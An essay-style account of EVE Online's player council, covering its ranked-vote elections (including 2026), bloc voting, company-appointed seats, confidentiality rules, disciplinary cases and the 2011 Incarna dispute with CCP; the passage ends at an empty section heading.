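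Under Trebor's draft, voters would still choose one candidate, and each candidate would announce in advance who should receive their votes if they were eliminated. When a candidate won, all their votes would leave the count, including any they didn't need to win. EvilweaselFinance, a Goonswarm player, called this "utterly unacceptable" because it penalised the supporters of popular candidates, and argued that a proper system would pass the surplus on. Other players suspected the draft was a scheme to keep The Mittani off the council. Alekseyev Karrde, a council member, replied that The Mittani would probably have won under any system.

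CCP introduced the single transferable vote for the 2013 election, using a version that transferred surplus votes. Engadget's *How one player helped to reform EVE Online's election system* (2013) credited Trebor with pushing the change through. Voters could rank up to fourteen candidates, a limit that later fell to ten.

### How the votes are counted

CCP uses a variant called the Wright system. A copy of its counting script kept by the player fuzzysteve shows the steps:

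1. The program counts the ballots that name at least one remaining candidate. It divides that number by the number of seats plus one, adds one, and drops any fraction. The result is the Droop quota, the number of votes that guarantees a seat.
2. Each ballot goes to its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Anyone who reaches the quota provisionally wins a seat.
3. A winner's surplus passes to the next names on the same ballots at reduced value. If a candidate has 4,000 votes and the quota is 3,000, each ballot moves on with a quarter of its value.
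4. If seats are still empty when there are no more surpluses to transfer, the program eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes. It then starts again from the first step, with every ballot back at full value.

The count ends when enough candidates to fill the seats reach the quota in a single round, or when only as many candidates remain as there are seats. The quota usually falls during the count because some ballots run out of names.

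One ballot can help elect several people. In 2013, according to CCP Games' *CSM8 Election Statistics*, 3,964 accounts submitted an identical list of fourteen names headed by mynnna, a Goonswarm member. Electing mynnna used 44 per cent of each ballot's value, and another 39 per cent went to the second name, Kesper North. The third candidate had already lost and the fourth had enough votes, so 16 per cent went to the fifth, Sala Cameron. The last 1 per cent went to James Arget, at the bottom of the list.

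CCP calculated that 85 per cent of votes helped determine who sat on the 2013 council, up from 30 per cent in 2012. CCP also gave a figure of 53 per cent for 2012, but this covers only the top seven of the fourteen members, so comparing it with the 2013 figure understates the improvement.

CCP Dolan (2013), in *CSM8 Elections Dates and Wright STV Voting Code*, released the vote-counting script for review two days before voting opened, and Trebor posted an independent version that gave the same results on test files. CCP has also published anonymous ballots after elections, so outsiders can recount the votes, but they cannot check how many accounts one person used or how CCP screened the candidates.

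### The election of November 2026

In the 2026 election, 53 candidates competed for ten seats, and players cast 32,675 votes. Dividing that total by eleven, adding one and dropping the fraction gives a quota of 2,971. The same calculation for 2017 gives 2,844, the quota that Imperium News reported. The 2026 figure is an upper limit, because the script ignores ballots that name no remaining candidate, which can lower the opening quota. In 2022, for example, the formula gives 2,802 for all votes cast, but Imperium News' *CSM 17 Results Announced* put the first quota at 2,661.

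The large alliances publish recommended ballots for their members to copy. wilhelm2451 (2026), in *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives*, gives the number of accounts that followed three of them:

| Alliance | Accounts on its recommended ballot | Share of all votes | Number of quotas | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goonswarm Federation | 6,470 | 19.8% | 2.18 | 3 |
| Fraternity | 2,029 | 6.2% | 0.68 | 1 |
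| Brave Collective | 1,081 | 3.3% | 0.36 | 1 |

Wilhelm2451, a Goonswarm member, attributes the group's three seats to this discipline, but the recommended ballot accounts for only part of the result. Two of its candidates, Zintage Enaka and hyprviper1, won in the first round, while the third, Sopleb, did not win until round 22. Three seats at the opening quota require 8,913 votes, about 2,400 more than the identical ballots supplied. The rest must have come from people who voted differently, perhaps allies or members who reordered the list, though a falling quota would have reduced the number required.

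Fraternity and Brave depended much more on outsiders. Fraternity's ballot was about 940 votes short of a quota and Brave's about 1,890 short, and their candidates did not win until rounds 41 and 42. As EVE News 24 (2014) pointed out, a candidate who cannot reach the quota alone needs a place on other people's lists. Alliances therefore have a reason to bargain before the vote.

The last three winners were elected in round 43, the latest round possible with 53 candidates and ten seats. Arhont Sibirskii represents wormhole space, which players reach through shifting passages. Kshal Aideron and Mike Azariah come from high sec, where the game's police punish attackers, and Azariah belongs to no alliance. The other two seats went to Pandoralica of The Initiative, another null sec alliance, and Itaer from low sec, where law enforcement is weaker.

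### Turnout since 2008

The 2021 total was the fifth highest up to that time, so the earlier totals not given exactly here were no higher.

| Year | Council | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | CSM 1–4 | under 38,086 each |
| 2010 | CSM 5 | 39,433 |
| 2011 | CSM 6 | 49,096 |
| 2012 | CSM 7 | 59,109 (16.63% of eligible accounts) |
| 2013 | CSM 8 | 49,702 |
| 2014 | CSM 9 | under 38,086 |
| 2015 | CSM 10 | under 38,086 |
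| 2016 | CSM 11 | 22,366 |
| 2017 | CSM 12 | 31,274 |
| 2018 | CSM 13 | under 38,086 |
| 2019 | CSM 14 | under 38,086 |
| 2020 | CSM 15 | 36,120 |
| 2021 | CSM 16 | 38,086 |
| 2022 | CSM 17 | 30,814 |
| 2023 | CSM 18 | 47,155 |
| 2024 | CSM 19 | 35,701 |
| 2025 | CSM 20 | 49,870 |
| 2026 | CSM 21 | 32,675 |

The 2012 turnout percentage implies about 355,000 eligible accounts, so roughly five out of six did not vote, even though that year had the highest vote total. Vote totals are a poor guide to enthusiasm in other years because the number of subscriptions also changes.

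CCP Games' *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025) reported "49,870 voters", although the number counts accounts rather than people. The company kept the polls open for two weeks that year instead of one. It also gave a small ship to each account that voted, so a player with five subscriptions could collect five. In 2026, voting lasted twelve days and the number of accounts that voted fell by about a third.

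Low turnout strengthens a disciplined bloc by lowering the quota. If 2026 had drawn as many votes as 2025, the quota would have been 4,534, and Goonswarm's 6,470 identical ballots would have been worth 1.43 quotas instead of 2.18.

### Do the null sec alliances capture the council?

The complaint is old. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reported that organised voting by null sec alliances had secured seats for several of their leading players. Before the 2013 election, The Mittani predicted that ranked voting would make this worse, in a passage DarthNefarius quoted in *CSM elections* (2013). He argued that a typical high sec voter would write down one or two names, while null sec voters would copy a complete list from their leaders. He believed that under ranked voting his 10,058 votes would have won him the top place and his allies the next three.

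He was right that short ballots lose much of their value. In 2013 more than 5,300 accounts listed only one candidate, and on average each of those ballots lost just over half its value when it ran out of names. The almost 17,000 ballots that ranked all fourteen candidates lost less than 1 per cent. Players outside high-security space also submitted short lists, but an alliance can protect its members from this mistake by handing out a full ballot.

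His prediction of four seats was too high. Under ranked voting, the quota in 2012 would have been 3,941, so his supporters had about two and a half quotas, enough for two seats and perhaps a third with outside help. Under the old plurality rules, they could have won four by dividing their votes evenly among four candidates, but they would have had to predict the result and tell each member whom to support. Ranked voting divides the votes automatically and makes it easier for a bloc to win its fair share of seats, but harder to win more than that.

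The number of seats also affects who wins. CCP cut the council from fourteen members to ten in 2017, which raised that year's quota from 2,085 to 2,844. Imperium News reran the count with fourteen seats and found that the same ten candidates would have won, along with four others. One of the four was Sullen Decimus, who appeared on the fifth-highest number of ballots but was usually ranked too low to benefit. Innominate was the first choice of only 680 accounts but won because he received over 90 per cent of the surplus from another candidate, Aryth. Imperium News concluded that ranked voting had stopped one huge group from dominating but that, with fewer seats, it favoured the leading candidates of several large groups over people acceptable to all of them.

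Defenders of the alliances can answer that organisation is a form of representation. Alliances are the communities in which many people play EVE, and a player who follows an alliance's recommendation may be trusting friends who have studied 53 campaign threads. High sec players are free to publish their own list. Alliance members can also change the order on their ballots, and Trebor advised players to treat any recommended ballot as a starting point. This defence is weaker where leaders pressure their members, and The Mittani himself wrote of "incentives/whipping methods". The published ballots show how many people copied a list, but not why they did.

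No single group appears to control the council of 2026. Six of its twelve members come from null sec, but they belong to four alliances, not all in the same coalition. Wilhelm2451 thought the spread was unusually even. However, players elected all six, so null sec holds 60 per cent of the ten elected seats. The company filled the other two seats with people from elsewhere. Whether 60 per cent is too much depends on how many players live in null sec, which the election results do not show.

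### The members chosen by the company

CCP introduced the two extra seats in 2023. According to CCP Games' *CSM 18 Announcement & Key Dates* (2023), players would still elect ten members, and the company would pick two more from the candidates who finished 11th to 20th. It would choose them mainly for knowledge useful to its development plans, some of which it could not reveal to voters. The two would have the same role as the elected members, and CCP said the change caused "no reduction in voter agency". CCP kept the arrangement a year later, and its *CSM 19* (2024) called the experiment "a resounding success".

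In 2013 the company already had a say in which council members travelled to summits in Iceland, as Ten Ton Hammer's *CCP Announces EVE CSM Election Schedule and Changes* reported. But voters had elected those members first.

The company's picks can bring in people whom a bloc-dominated vote leaves out. In 2026 it chose Switch 4, from low-security space, and Limited Liability, who focuses on the game's economy. Some picks also have their own following. Kshal Aideron was picked in 2023, missed out in 2024, and won an elected seat in 2026.

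The rule does not require CCP to correct an imbalance, though, or to follow the order in which candidates finished. In 2024 CCP picked youngpuke2 and Drake Iddon. The elimination order in EVE Ref's *CSM 19* places them 15th and 20th, so CCP passed over everyone from 11th to 14th and took the last person eligible. Two of the candidates it passed over, Itaer and Mike Azariah, were elected in 2026.

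Wilhelm2451 suspects that CCP uses its picks to find people who will repeat what it has already decided. The blogger's example is Switch 4, who is in the same alliance as youngpuke2. Wilhelm2451 expects Switch 4 to support changes that weaken null sec. As a Goonswarm member, wilhelm2451 has an interest in the matter, and CCP could also justify the choice by its recent work on low sec. In its 2024 and 2025 notices, CCP explained its picks only as rounding out "areas of expertise", so an outsider can't tell which motive it had.

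CCP could broaden the council without appointing anyone by letting voters fill all twelve seats. In 2026 this would have lowered the quota to 2,514 votes and made it easier for smaller groups to win. But voters might not elect people with the expertise CCP wants, and adding seats can make a winning candidate lose. When Imperium News recounted the 2017 ballots for twelve seats instead of ten, Yukiko Kami, who had won a seat in the original count, did not win one.

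CCP currently chooses two of the twelve members of the council that advises it. The ten elected members outnumber these picks, who may criticise CCP as freely as their colleagues do. But a member who wants another term and expects to finish just outside the top ten in the vote has a reason to avoid antagonising CCP.

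## How EVE Online's council advises the company

CCP created the council because many players had stopped trusting its staff. In early 2007 a player called Kugutsumen published evidence that Band of Brothers, one of EVE's most powerful alliances, knew it had CCP developers among its members, which company policy forbade. He had found the evidence in the private forums of Reikoku, a group within the alliance. One of the developers, known as T20, had given Reikoku "blueprint originals", the plans players use to make ships and ammunition. A good one could be worth a fortune. *"Democracy" in a Virtual World*, Jessica Ireland's 2013 master's thesis in anthropology at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, reports the more damaging charge that CCP had known since June 2006 and had left the blueprints in the game for eight months.

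All EVE players share one world, so a gift to one group can hurt everyone else. Some players believed that profits from the blueprints had helped pay for a war that destroyed another alliance, Ascendant Frontier. CCP made the anger worse by banning Kugutsumen and deleting forum threads. It also set up an internal affairs department to look for abuses by developers, and considered the matter settled.

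After months of unrest, CCP's chief executive, Hilmar Pétursson, decided that players should elect people to examine the company. He compared EVE to a nation whose government faces charges of corruption and "can't just keep saying, 'We are not corrupt.'" The new body took its name from an earlier council. Pétur Jóhannes Óskarsson, the CCP employee who ran the project, told Sutich in *WarCry Q&A* that CCP had picked that council from volunteers in 2003 and that it had faded away in 2004.

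Other commentators on virtual worlds were interested but cautious. In *Eve democratic?*, the game designer Raph Koster said he felt ambivalent and quoted a player who sarcastically said the inspectors would never be stooges of the biggest guilds. On the blog Terra Nova, the anthropologist Thomas Malaby, who later supervised Ireland's thesis, called the plan striking because developers usually kept players at a distance.

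### A voice without formal power

Óskarsson, whom players know as CCP Xhagen, argued for an elected council in a founding paper CCP released in late 2007. He described EVE's players as a society that had developed from scavengers to tribes to a civilisation of large alliances. He drew heavily on the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had imagined how people without a government might come to form one. EVE's society existed entirely inside CCP's software, so Óskarsson thought it could not progress unless players gained "a larger role in exerting influence on the legislative powers of CCP".

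His model was deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss a question until they reach a reasoned agreement, which their representatives then act on. According to Ireland, he thought LambdaMOO had failed because it had no way to reach consensus before proposals went to the programmers. That explanation is doubtful, because LambdaMOO's players argued over petitions at length and still disagreed.

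In *The Council of Stellar Management*, the post that released the paper, CCP said it no longer considered the council an implementation of "Democracy" because people understood the word in too many ways. When it set out the election timetable in 2008, CCP stressed that the council "will not have any formal power within CCP" and would only advise. Óskarsson's summary, which EVE University Wiki reproduces in its article *Council of Stellar Management*, instead offered members "a voice inside CCP".

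The paper and the announcement are compatible, since a person can influence a decision without having a vote on it. But players who read about legislative powers could easily have expected more than influence. Óskarsson said in an interview quoted by Ireland that CCP needed money to survive and "cannot actually allow the players to take that control out of our hands". Richard Bartle, a pioneer of virtual worlds whom CCP had invited to speak at its 2007 fan convention, was harsher, telling CCP that players would have power only as long as they did what the company wanted.

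In June 2008 nine elected players flew to Reykjavik for the first summit. The Escapist described them sitting across a long table from a council of CCP employees, with Ágúst Ingþórsson, a University of Iceland official, moderating. CCP also took the players to Þingvellir, where Iceland's medieval parliament had met, and its economist called them "the first chieftains of the Internet". The comparison was apt in one respect, since, as Ireland points out, the old parliament also had no central authority to enforce its decisions.

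### From inspecting the company to reviewing its designs

The early councils inspected CCP. Óskarsson said members could "look at every nook and cranny" and see that the staff had not made the game to win it. According to Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2009), each council met the internal affairs department when it visited Iceland, and these meetings did much to restore trust. Members could learn how CCP looked for dishonest employees but had no authority to discipline them.

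The council's main work was collecting requests. Any player could propose a topic but had to persuade at least one council member to raise it, according to CCP's *What is this Council of Stellar Management anyway?* Players posted ideas in a forum called the Assembly Hall, where others could add their support. The council voted on the popular ones and took a list to Iceland. CCP then decided which requests were feasible and desirable.

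By May 2009 the council had raised 128 topics, and CCP had turned down only nine, according to an interview with Óskarsson quoted in Slashdot's *CCP Speaks On Player-Elected Advisors For EVE Online*. For the other 119, CCP had only added the request to its backlog, the list of work waiting for developers, or moved it up that list. One of Ireland's informants remembered a time when the council had submitted more than 150 issues "of which maybe 10 had been dealt with". Another said that an approved proposal might wait 18 months before anyone began work on it. Councils then served six-month terms, so the council that made the proposal would have left office long before.

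Council members felt ignored, and at the third council's summit one of them, Zastrow, begged CCP to "USE US!" as a sounding board. CCP gradually began asking the council about planned features before releasing them. The best-known result was the skill training queue. EVE characters learn skills one at a time, in real time, and the queue lets a player line up several in advance. The fifth council said in CCP's *The CSM blogs* that its predecessors had strongly encouraged CCP to introduce it. CCP's John Turbefield also credited the council's influence in an interview for Thomsen's *The Politics of Creative Ownership* (2011). Since both sides gave the council some credit, it probably did influence the decision, although neither said that CCP would have rejected the idea otherwise.

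The council's purpose changed along with this work. An informant told Ireland that, as the T20 affair receded, players cared less about oversight and more about whether the council could get anything done. Members now had to work with the people they had originally come to inspect, and needed their goodwill.

### The council as a stakeholder

In 2010 CCP tried to give the council a regular place in its planning. The company used Scrum, a method in which small teams of programmers work through a list of tasks in short periods. In Scrum, a stakeholder is someone who is supposed to get an agreed benefit from a project. CCP's stakeholders already included its marketing and customer support departments, and the fourth council persuaded the company to make the fifth council a stakeholder too. The fifth council was also the first to serve a full year.

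Keith Neilson wrote in *An inside look at EVE Online's CSM* that members now had an equal say with CCP's internal teams. But in their blog about the first planning round, in August 2010, the members complained of "an unequal footing". A CCP employee, whom they called their champion, represented them at the planning meetings, so they could not answer other departments' arguments or change their own requests in response. They could follow the progress of their own items but could not see the full backlog or find out before the meeting what other groups wanted.

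Their account is more convincing because they were describing how the process worked, and Stephan Pirson, a member of the sixth council, told Thomsen much the same a year later. Stakeholder status gave the council a claim on developers' time, which someone at CCP had to weigh against other claims.

CCP included fourteen items connected with the council in its plan for the winter expansion, a large free update to the game. It sorted tasks by urgency. A "Must" could delay the whole release, a "Should" was important but could be postponed, and a "Could" was something developers hoped to include. The fourteen items were one Must, nine Shoulds and four Coulds. Ten came from lists the council had prepared for the meeting, and four from discussions at its June summit. Developers had also finished five other council requests over the summer, including a shorter wait between forum posts.

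Most of these items were small, such as different icons for two kinds of engine and a warning when a subscription was about to expire. The status also helped with some larger matters. Neilson reported that CCP consulted the council extensively before deciding to release the expansion in three stages, partly at the council's suggestion, to allow more polishing.

By December 2010 the council had submitted more than 70 proposals about the game's interface. CCP had finished or started more than half, rejected six outright, and wanted to refine or investigate the rest. This was much better than the "maybe 10" of earlier years, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The earlier figure is an informant's recollection of completed work on all kinds of requests, while the later one includes unfinished work and covers only the interface, where changes are easiest.

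### One request, from a player poll to finished code

EVE has thousands of items, and many belong to families that differ in quality, which the game expresses as a number called the meta level. Players wanted to see this number beside each item when they looked through a list of their possessions. The request took the following route in 2010:

1. Before the August meeting, the fifth council reviewed every outstanding request from earlier councils and asked players to help rank them by importance.
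2. The members filtered the results and sorted them into small, medium and large jobs, according to how much work they expected each to need. The meta level request was on these lists.
3. The council's champion took the lists into the planning meeting.
4. The planners turned the request into a "story", a one-sentence description of what a player should be able to do, and marked it as a Could.
5. Developers took it on during a sprint and extended it. Players would also be able to show or hide columns for an item's category and technology level, and to do so in several windows.

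Developers had finished the feature for the winter expansion by the time the council reported on it that autumn. Neilson wrote that the expansion's first stage consisted of small fixes and tweaks, many based on the council's proposals.

The players' ranking mattered in this case because it showed CCP which of many easy improvements people wanted most, but it was not binding. CCP decided how urgent the feature was and could have dropped a "Could" feature at any time if a "Must" feature had run into trouble.

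### How influence worked in practice

Ireland's research began in April 2012 and lasted about a year. She joined a player corporation with some 1,700 active members and interviewed council members, ordinary players and a few CCP developers, mostly over Skype or by text chat. She found the ordinary players by snowball sampling, in which each contact introduces others. She doesn't give the total number of interviews, and to protect identities she doesn't distinguish current from former council members. Her study is therefore a good guide to how insiders saw the council, but it can't show how many players agreed with them.

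She found that little of Óskarsson's deliberative democracy had survived. The sixth council, elected in 2011, stopped holding weekly meetings and voting on players' proposals. It set up a permanent Skype channel with developers, including EVE's senior producer, and made decisions by general agreement. Many of the members she spoke to no longer read the forums and asked players to send them good ideas directly, which saved them a great deal of time. But a player who emails a council member doesn't first have to convince anyone else, and members' informal conversations tended to be with people from their own alliances.

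The members lacked formal power, so they cultivated relationships. Hans Jagerblitzen of the seventh council wrote, "Influence is our greatest asset, and it is earned, not granted." Ireland argues that players judged the council as they would an alliance at war, by quick decisions and visible victories. Most players she spoke to considered the sixth council, which fought CCP openly in 2011, the most productive up to then. The seventh worked quietly with a single development team on a new bounty system. One informant said people were already calling that council a failure a quarter of the way through its term.

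In *The Lawless Frontier of Deep Space* (2014), Melissa de Zwart and Sal Humphreys, working in law and media studies at the University of Adelaide, examine EVE's contracts, CCP's statements and players' public writing, using two controversies as case studies. They conclude that the council is a consultative committee and that its description as a deliberative democracy is "simply an illusion". In their view, the council's power comes from publicity and its ability to mobilise other players.

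De Zwart and Humphreys also treat membership as unpaid work. Robert Woodhead, who served on the fifth and sixth councils, told Thomsen that he had found himself with "a non-paying job for a year" that took two or three hours a day. The fifth council recruited players for CCP's server tests and warned its engineers when a large battle was coming. De Zwart and Humphreys hesitate to call this exploitation because members know what they are giving and receive status and some influence over the game in return.

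Ireland puts more weight on private access than de Zwart and Humphreys do, and her interviews show that private access can conflict with publicity. The fifth council was open about its dealings with CCP, and some developers became wary of it because players attacked whichever employee's name appeared on an unpopular announcement. The sixth council revealed less about its conversations, and developers talked to it more freely. Members who lost an argument could take it to the public, but they risked hearing less from CCP afterwards.

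### A term under the current rules

CCP's current rules, also titled *The Council of Stellar Management*, describe the council as "a player advocacy group" and do not mention stakeholder status. The founding paper, which CCP revised over the years, is no longer in force.

A new member first signs a non-disclosure agreement with CCP. The twelve members then meet regularly online with developers and CCP's community staff, and can use some of the company's internal sites. Their main contact is the CSM manager, a CCP employee who currently goes by CCP Swift. CCP promises to consult them on its long-term priorities, on ideas that may never reach the game, and on features that are nearly finished. They may see exact costs and statistics for nearly finished features early, though usually only shortly ahead of the public.

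Once each term, CCP invites all twelve council members to Iceland for a five-day summit and pays for their flights and accommodation. Anyone who can't travel may join remotely. Members test unfinished features, give presentations and work with the development teams, and any member can ask for a session on a particular subject. They also help make material for EVE's own channels. CCP gives members free subscriptions for up to five accounts while they serve.

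The members are supposed to bring players' opinions to CCP throughout the year. CCP promises never to ask them to speak for the company or adopt its views. They are free to criticise CCP as long as they do not reveal confidential information or deliberately misrepresent what happened in a discussion.

Published minutes have been the best way for voters to learn what happens at a summit. In June 2010 the fifth council pressed CCP to repair old features before adding new ones, which was the council's most popular proposal on the forums. CCP refused, and players were furious to learn from the minutes that it did not intend to return to older features for about 18 months. Over the next six months CCP published far more about its progress and formed a team to reduce lag, the delays that had made large battles unplayable. The lag alone gave CCP a strong reason to act, but Neilson thought the company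 could not have ignored the reaction to the minutes.

CCP could also hold minutes back. Players waited a long time for the minutes of an emergency summit in the summer of 2011. CCP Xhagen explained, in remarks reported by Engadget, that both the company and the council had to approve minutes before release. Later minutes could be quite detailed. The minutes CCP (2014) published for a September summit attribute remarks to named people, for example on whether outside programmers may pass on players' private data, so voters could see what their representatives had argued. However, one of Ireland's informants said that recording the meetings made staff careful about saying anything their bosses might dislike.

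The current rules don't require CCP or the council to publish minutes, although EVE University Wiki lists producing them among the duties of the council's secretary.

### What members cannot tell their voters

Secrecy benefits players as well as CCP. If members could repeat everything they heard, CCP would probably show them only finished plans, when it was too late to change much. Players might also mistake an early idea for a promise. And in EVE's market, someone who knows that a ship is about to improve can buy up its parts and resell them at a large profit.

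Members have to treat everything CCP tells them as private until both sides agree to share it. They also need the consent of everyone involved before they describe discussions among themselves. A member who argued against a bad idea may therefore be unable to prove it, especially if the argument succeeded, because the idea never appeared and voters may not know it existed.

Gregory Russo, a council member quoted by Ireland, also said that members could not announce a feature before CCP did, and that if they later claimed to have inspired it, they seemed to be "engaging [in] sleazy politics" or taking credit for the developers' work. Voters at the next election therefore have to rely heavily on a member's reputation, public writing and alliance. De Zwart and Humphreys observe that information can flow freely from players to CCP, while CCP completely controls what comes back.

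CCP could relax this without giving away trade secrets. For example, it could let members publish their positions on a feature after its release, or report how many of them had opposed it. CCP already accepts that players should know what opportunity the council had to comment on a feature, but it would be much more useful for them to know what each representative said.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for the council to do its original job. In 2013, towards the end of the seventh council's term, a frequently absent member called Darius III leaked records of the council's private Skype channel, claiming they revealed misconduct by a developer. Ireland, writing while CCP was still investigating, reports that most players dismissed the leak as a bid for attention. Under the current rules, a member who suspects misconduct by CCP must immediately take it to the CSM manager, who is a CCP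 employee, and can't tell players about the discussion unless CCP agrees.

### Inside information and the power to dismiss

Members have sometimes misused what they learned. In 2009 Larkonis Trassler of the third council resigned after using knowledge from a visit to CCP's headquarters to profit in the game. Engadget reported that CCP noticed at once, while Woodhead told Thomsen that Trassler "came clean and apologized" after having had too much beer, and both accounts can be true. By 2011 one other member had been forced to leave for breaking the non-disclosure agreement.

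CCP has also punished a representative for conduct unrelated to secrets. In March 2012 The Mittani, who led the sixth council, spoke as an alliance leader at CCP's fan convention. He had been drinking and mocked a player who had written about wanting to die. He then gave the audience the player's character name and invited them to drive the player to suicide. CCP banned The Mittani from the game for 30 days. He apologised, offered to resign from the council, and declined to chair the next one, although he had just won the most votes in its election. De Zwart and Humphreys say at one point that CCP excluded him from the council, but the company's statement, as they quote it, mentions only the ban.

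They question whether he had broken the game's terms, since he was speaking on a stage in Iceland. CCP answered that it had broadcast the panel itself, which made the panel much like an official forum. Few people would defend what he said, but the case established that CCP could decide for itself how far its rules reached, even when the offender was the most popular representative in the game.

On 8 April 2019 CCP announced a much heavier punishment. It had concluded that Brisc Rubal, a member of the thirteenth council, had given confidential information to a member of his alliance and that another member had used it for illicit trades. According to EN24's *Announcement* (2019), which reprinted the notice, CCP removed Brisc Rubal from the council, permanently banned all his accounts and barred him from future elections. It banned two other players for a year and confiscated the game money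 and property associated with them.

Brian Schoeneman, a former politician in the United States, played Brisc Rubal. PC Games Insider (2019) reported that the accusation against him came from the council. But CCP investigated the case, reached the verdict and chose the penalties on its own. It also published its conclusions, telling all the game's players and the press that he was guilty.

Nine days later, CCP's *Interim Statement on Brisc Rubal Follow-up Investigation* (2019) said that the company had spoken further with the people affected and was reviewing its evidence. On 25 April, CCP Grendel (2019) wrote in *Final Statement On Brisc Rubal Follow Up Investigation* that the original findings "were incorrect". The review found that none of the three players had broken the agreement or used privileged information to gain an advantage. The company apologised to them, and to the rest of the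 council for failing to work with it carefully enough.

CCP deserves some credit for admitting the mistake within 17 days, but it conducted both the first investigation and the review itself. Brisc Rubal's voters could not protect or restore his seat, and his fellow council members had no vote on the penalty.

Under the current rules, CCP may still dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct or the non-disclosure agreement, take further action under the game's licence, and exclude the person from later councils. The rules provide no outside appeal and no way for voters to recall a member. By contrast, LambdaMOO's arbitrators could overturn one another's decisions, at least until 1996.

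The reversal did allow the accused to return to public life in EVE. Brisc Rubal later served on the council until he reached the term limit, and Pandoralica, one of the two players CCP had wrongly banned for a year, sits on the 2026 council.

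## When council and company disagree

CCP released Incarna, an expansion of EVE, on 21 June 2011 (CCP CAPSLOCK, *Patch Notes for Incarna*, 2011). Since 2007 the company had been promising that players would be able to leave their ships and walk around space stations as human characters, meeting one another in shops and bars. Incarna gave each player a single room of about 10 by 15 feet, which looked the same wherever they docked. PC Gamer's *How greedy microtransactions sparked EVE Online's disastrous Summer of Rage*, by the EVE historian Andrew Groen, describes how the room replaced the hangar, where players had liked to rotate and admire their ships, a pastime they called "ship spinning". The room also ran badly on some computers, which mattered to people who played several accounts at once.

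### The cash shop and the leaks

Incarna also opened the Noble Exchange, a shop that sold clothes for the new characters, although other players could not enter the room to see what a character was wearing. Players paid in a currency called Aurum, which ultimately cost somebody real money. A basic shirt cost the equivalent of around $40, boots $25 and a metal monocle $70 or more, while a month's subscription to the game cost $15.

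Clothes did not affect who won a battle, but players feared that CCP would go on to sell ships or "gold ammo", better ammunition available only for real money. Players manufacture most of EVE's ships and ammunition, and lose them permanently when they are destroyed. If CCP sold better ones, it would undercut the manufacturers, and other players would have to pay to keep up.

On 22 June somebody inside CCP leaked an issue of the staff newsletter, *Fearless*, to Kugutsumen.com, a forum named after the player who had exposed the T20 affair. The issue's cover read "Greed is Good?", and the editorial called EVE a "Golden Goose" that should sell virtual goods to help pay for the company's other games, the PlayStation 3 shooter Dust 514 and the vampire game World of Darkness. CCP staff explained that the newsletter deliberately printed provocative arguments to start debates.

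Hilmar Pétursson, the chief executive, emailed all his employees the next day, and that email leaked too. He reported that the shop had sold 52 monocles in 40 hours, or about $3,600 worth at $70 each. He called the complaints predictable and said this was a time to "look at what our players do and less of what they say".

Arnar Gylfason, EVE's senior producer, whom players knew as CCP Zulu, made matters worse on Friday 24 June with a post that compared the monocle to a pair of $1,000 jeans. Players gathered in Jita, the game's busiest trading system, and circled and fired at a statue that no weapon could damage. Groen writes that thousands joined in and slowed the server. MCV's *Eve returns to growth after summer protests* put the number at about 1,500. Thousands of players also cancelled subscriptions on their secondary accounts. On Sunday 26 June, Gylfason announced an emergency meeting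 with the council.

### The emergency meeting

The council met Gylfason and two lead designers in Reykjavik on 30 June and 1 July. Its chairman, Alexander Gianturco, known as The Mittani, described the meeting in Gamereactor's *The Mittani*. He compared ordinary summits to congressional hearings, at which the council called in a department and its staff had to answer questions. This meeting dealt only with Incarna, and the agenda included the number of people who had cancelled. The members were angry because they thought CCP could have avoided the crisis by taking their advice on how to talk to players.

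In *CCP interview with EDGE Magazine (Extended Cut)*, CCP's publicist, CCP Manifest (2011), said the council had arrived with clear instructions from its voters and wanted proof that the company had no bad intentions. He had not been in the room, but had spoken to people from both sides.

On 2 July CCP Navigator (2011), in *Accord reached at CCP's special summit*, published a statement from each side and a video of Gylfason and The Mittani together. PC Gamer's *Eve Online emergency Incarna meeting* noticed how different the two statements were in tone. CCP was "very happy" with the meeting. The council was "shocked and appalled" at how badly the company had planned the shop, and it sympathised with players whom Pétursson's email had disgusted. On most practical points, however, they had reached agreement:

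| Issue | The council's position | What CCP agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Items that affect combat | CCP should promise never to sell them | It had "no plans" to sell them and would discuss doubtful cases with the council early |
| The old hangar view | CCP should bring it back | A similar view at a later date, and an option to switch off the new room until then |
| Shop prices | CCP had explained them badly and offered too few cheap items | Posts explaining the prices, and more cheap items |
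| Playing several accounts at once | The new room made this too demanding for players' computers | A published hardware standard for doing so |

CCP kept its word on the hangar. By 21 October players were discussing its recent return in the forum thread *CCP Hillmar Interview* (2011).

The council failed to get CCP to say "never". Vile Rat, another Goonswarm member of the council, had been unable to attend and thought CCP should have made that commitment. The Mittani told Gamereactor that those present had asked for it and CCP had refused. He doubted it would have made much difference, because hardly anyone would have believed it, and he thought anyone who trusted a corporation was a fool. He underrated a public promise. Like the five published criteria for petitions at LambdaMOO, a "never" would not have forced the operator to do anything, but every player could have seen whether CCP broke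 it.

Players could not see CCP's business plans, so they had to rely on the council's judgement. CCP had shown the plans to council members under their non-disclosure agreement. According to CCP, the members agreed that nothing they saw would give people who invested money an unfair advantage over people who invested time. The council said separately that it was convinced CCP had no plans to sell anything that affected the game.

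Gylfason used this endorsement at a press conference about a week later, which Space Junkie (2011) transcribed in *CCP'S Press Conference About Micro-Transactions And Incarna*. A reporter asked whether CCP might sell conveniences that fell short of "game-breaking". Gylfason said he couldn't answer that properly in an hour. He said the council had discussed it for two days and, from "an independent position", had approved the company's plan.

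### Seventy days for the minutes

CCP normally published the minutes soon after a summit, but this time they appeared on 9 September, 70 days after the meeting ended. CCP Xhagen (2011), in *CSM Special Summit*, explained that both sides had strong opinions about the content, presentation and tone, and that reaching a compromise had taken a long time. One player was less charitable and, citing council members' blogs, complained that CCP had been trying to put words into the members' mouths.

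The minutes disappointed many people who had waited for them. CCP Fallout (2011) announced them in the forum thread *New Dev Blog*, where one reader thought they read like a CCP press release and others found nothing in them that they hadn't already heard. Mark Heard, a council member and former CCP designer who played as Seleene, replied that the council as a whole was satisfied. The council's right to withhold approval had let it hold out for minutes it could accept, but voters had nothing to read in the meantime.

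### The September campaign

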